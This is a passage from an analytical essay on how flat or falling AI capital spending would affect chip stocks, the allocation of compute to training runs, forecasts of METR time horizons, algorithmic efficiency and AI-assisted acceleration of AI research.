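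Without Amodei's explanation, outsiders could have mistaken the returned chips and the late run for signs of financial trouble. They could also make the opposite mistake, because a developer that can't afford its next run has an obvious reason to call the delay a safety measure. Anthropic's published accounts make that hard to do, but OpenAI doesn't publish any.

A voluntary delay wouldn't save Anthropic much money at first, because it owes its largest cloud suppliers minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It could use the chips for other research or for serving customers during the delay. But if several developers delayed for long enough to need fewer new chips, rents would fall, and lenders might cut funding for data centers even though the developers had slowed down by choice. Fitzgerald expects the four largest spenders to reach $1 trillion of capex in 2027 only if there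 is no serious "pacing" of the AI market.

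## What slower spending would do to training runs and AI progress

If investors stopped raising capital budgets, developers would still have more computing power every year, because they would keep adding new chips to the ones already running. Training runs could also keep growing, but much more slowly than they have since 2020.

### How much computing flat spending buys

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has just tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 30 million. If buyers keep spending what they spent to add those 20 million, and computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold each year, they add 26 million in the first year, bringing the stock to 56 million. They then add about 34 million in the second year and 44 million in the third. The table shows how many times larger the stock becomes under this and three other assumptions, ignoring retired chips.

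| Yearly spending | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 2.5× | 2.3× | 2.3× | 12.9× |
| Stays flat | 1.9× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 4.5× |
| Halves once, then stays flat | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 2.7× |
| Halves every year | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.9× |

Flat spending adds so much at first because it stays at a record level. In the example, the last year's purchases make up two-thirds of all the chips. As the stock gets larger, its growth falls toward the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar. Retiring old chips would change little for a few years, because if the stock had tripled three years in a row, less than 4% of it would be more than three years old.

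After three years of flat spending, a frontier training run that kept the same length and share of the world's chips would be 4.5 times larger. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would be 125 times larger.

Flat capex is also different from a flat compute bill. A company that buys chips still has them the next year, but a developer that rents them has to pay again. If the developer's bill stays the same and rents fall in line with the cost of new computing, it gets only 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. If rents rise, as they did in early 2026, it gets less.

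### Moving chips to the largest run

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research and training in 2025 and the rest on serving users. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the research and training share was closer to 73% in the first half of 2026. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. MiniMax's share was higher, largely because of one video model, and Denain and Wu put it at about 12% without that model. They also warn that these are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

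A developer can therefore protect its largest run for a while by taking chips from everything else. Suppose it has 100 units of computing and uses 6 for final runs, 54 for other research and 40 for serving users. It wants the final runs to keep growing fivefold a year:

| Units of computing | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 6 | 30 | 150 |
| Left for other uses, if the total grows with flat industry capex | 94 | 157 | 149 |
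| Left for other uses, if industry capex halves once | 94 | 113 | 50 |
| Left for other uses, if the developer's rental bill stays flat | 94 | 100 | 19 |

The developer could manage the first year easily in all three cases. In the second year, flat industry capex would leave slightly less for work other than the final runs than the year before, when more customers would probably want the product. With a flat rental bill, the developer would have to give up four-fifths of that other work. By the third year, the final runs would take 750 units, more than the developer would have in total.

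Moving chips from serving customers to training is expensive. Anthropic earned about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar of that computing brought in nearly $7. If all of that computing was in use, moving $1 billion of it to training could have cost almost $7 billion in revenue. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic cut its least profitable uses first.

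A developer could free some chips without losing customers by serving them more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that ratio, the developer in the example could do the same work for its users with 23 units instead of 40. The 17 units saved would be nearly three times what it originally used for final runs. But some of the improvement probably came from newer chips, so a developer that had stopped buying them would gain less.

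A company can cut computing for research more easily than computing for customers, at least at first, because canceling an experiment doesn't drive customers away. But the next model may be worse as a result. How much worse depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on computing power.

### A forecast based on compute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

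Their model has two equations:

time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is "effective" compute. If *A* doubles, the same chips can train a model that used to need twice as many. *E* is the compute used for experiments. A larger *β* means improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, and a larger *λ* means extra experiments help more. The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labor, limits progress.

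Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If experiments grow quickly, that rate rises, which makes *A* grow faster, until *A*^*β* is growing as fast as *E*^*λ*. From then on

growth rate of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth rate of *E*

Now let training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, so that both grow at the same rate. Write *γ* for the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Then

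growth rate of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × growth rate of research compute

Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, so *γ* must have been steady too. If *γ* remains steady, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant *γ* on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon across 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. The gains leveled off slightly for the largest models.

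The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projection, as reported by The Information in September 2025. On that path, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Models would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

The delay is longer at 80% because models are further from that goal. If growth halves today, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one six years away takes twelve. Whitfill and colleagues also let *γ* decline as compute rises, which lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

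The evidence is weakest for the claim that compute drives algorithmic progress. Two quantities that both grow steadily for six years will be proportional whether or not one causes the other. The Llama and Qwen test supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but it holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show that running fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress.

OpenAI's budget doesn't fit the model very well either. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ* ÷ *β*. At that value, putting about half of a fixed research budget into training maximizes effective compute in the long run, but OpenAI put only about a tenth into final runs. Perhaps experiments are worth more than the estimate implies, or much of the other spending was for something else, such as producing training data. If neither is true, developers could shift a good deal of compute to their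 largest runs without slowing progress much.

### How the forecast looks now

OpenAI's later plans are bigger but follow a similar growth pattern. It has projected data-center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. With better chips, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year, close to the historical rate in the forecast.

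The slowdown would come later. In July, OpenAI planned to spend a total of $856 billion by 2030. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, that implies average spending growth of about 64% a year. If computing per dollar also grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.49 a year, OpenAI's computing would grow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 a year. In the model, time horizons would then double every nine to eleven months instead of every seven.

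They have been doubling much faster than that, about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the old relationship had held, OpenAI's research compute would also have grown about tenfold a year, but its total compute grew only about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025.

Something besides the quantity of compute must have contributed. One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Developers expanded it from a very small base, and it can't keep growing faster than total compute once it takes up a large part of the budget. Another candidate is help from AI systems in the research. The increase in speed had already appeared by January, when METR (2026) measured a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024,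 slightly shorter than the November figure.

The forecast's dates are too late if the November pace holds. The best public model had a time horizon of up to 27 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away, so models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in late summer 2027. If compute growth halved now and the growth of time horizons slowed with it, they would reach that point around mid-2028. The delay would be less than a year, compared with four years in the forecast, because models are already close to the milestone.

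The date when AI will reach a given time horizon is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the time horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date by about four months at the current pace.

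Time horizons may also be a poor guide to useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If these findings hold, a slowdown in spending would start from a lower level of practical ability and cause longer delays.

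### Better algorithms on the same chips

Others argue that better algorithms could keep AI improving even if compute stopped growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a standard measure fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

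If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute triples annually even on a fixed set of chips. With training compute also growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. Freezing training compute would therefore leave about 40% of the present rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, provided that algorithms kept improving as fast as before.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that efficiency gains would continue at the same pace if spending slowed. It attributes 88% of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, and to a later improvement in the balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have come from bigger budgets, and those gains would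 fade if runs stopped getting larger. The result relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments, and it is weak evidence about the years since 2023, when developers began relying much more on reinforcement learning.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The strongest evidence for progress without more compute comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on interviews and internal data, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, about 40% of Anthropic's current progress comes from the added help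 of AI.

Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measured acceleration drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from every developer are included.

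More importantly, Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so we can't tell from its record how much AI systems doing research would achieve on a fixed budget. These systems run on the same chips as everything else, and they also need chips for their experiments.

A smaller study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), tests one way AI can save compute. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and success was easy to measure.

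AI is less useful for deciding what to try. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If compute were scarce, researchers could run fewer experiments, so choosing the right ones would matter more.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more compute or human staff. Better models would have to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. By their calculation, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. The paper roughly estimates that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched. On these numbers, progress with fixed compute would gradually slow, though the gain per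 point has been rising and both figures are very uncertain.

In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, time horizons would take about five years to double if compute stayed flat and OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. If AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year instead, time horizons would double in about a year. These are rough estimates, because the same calculation gives a doubling time of ten months for the period when the true figure was seven. It also assumes that extra labor can always replace some compute. But if testing an idea takes a large experiment, adding AI researchers won't help much when they are all waiting for the same cluster.

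### Who would lose most

Smaller cloud companies would probably suffer first, because they need new loans to finish their data centers. If they failed, their chips would keep running under new owners, so slower spending would reduce future construction more than existing capacity.

OpenAI looks like the most exposed frontier developer. It spends $50 billion a year on compute, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. To eliminate its third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion by cutting compute alone, it would have to cut most of that spending, including on chips that earn revenue. Anthropic has larger reserves and roughly covers its own costs, but its minimum payments to cloud companies would limit how much it could save.

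Alphabet could even gain on its rivals. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of that. Alphabet could give DeepMind more without buying more chips, by renting less to outside customers as their contracts expired. It would lose cloud revenue, but some of the customers who lost capacity could be competing developers. Meta also owns most of its chips but has no cloud business to cut, so any extra chips for AI development would have to come from the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

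Developers far behind the leaders couldn't escape the effects of slower spending by copying them. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Both sums are a tiny fraction of OpenAI's budget, yet most of the money still went to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI argues that borrowing ideas doesn't remove the need for experiments, and that the leaders can copy smaller companies just as easily, especially when those companies publish their models.
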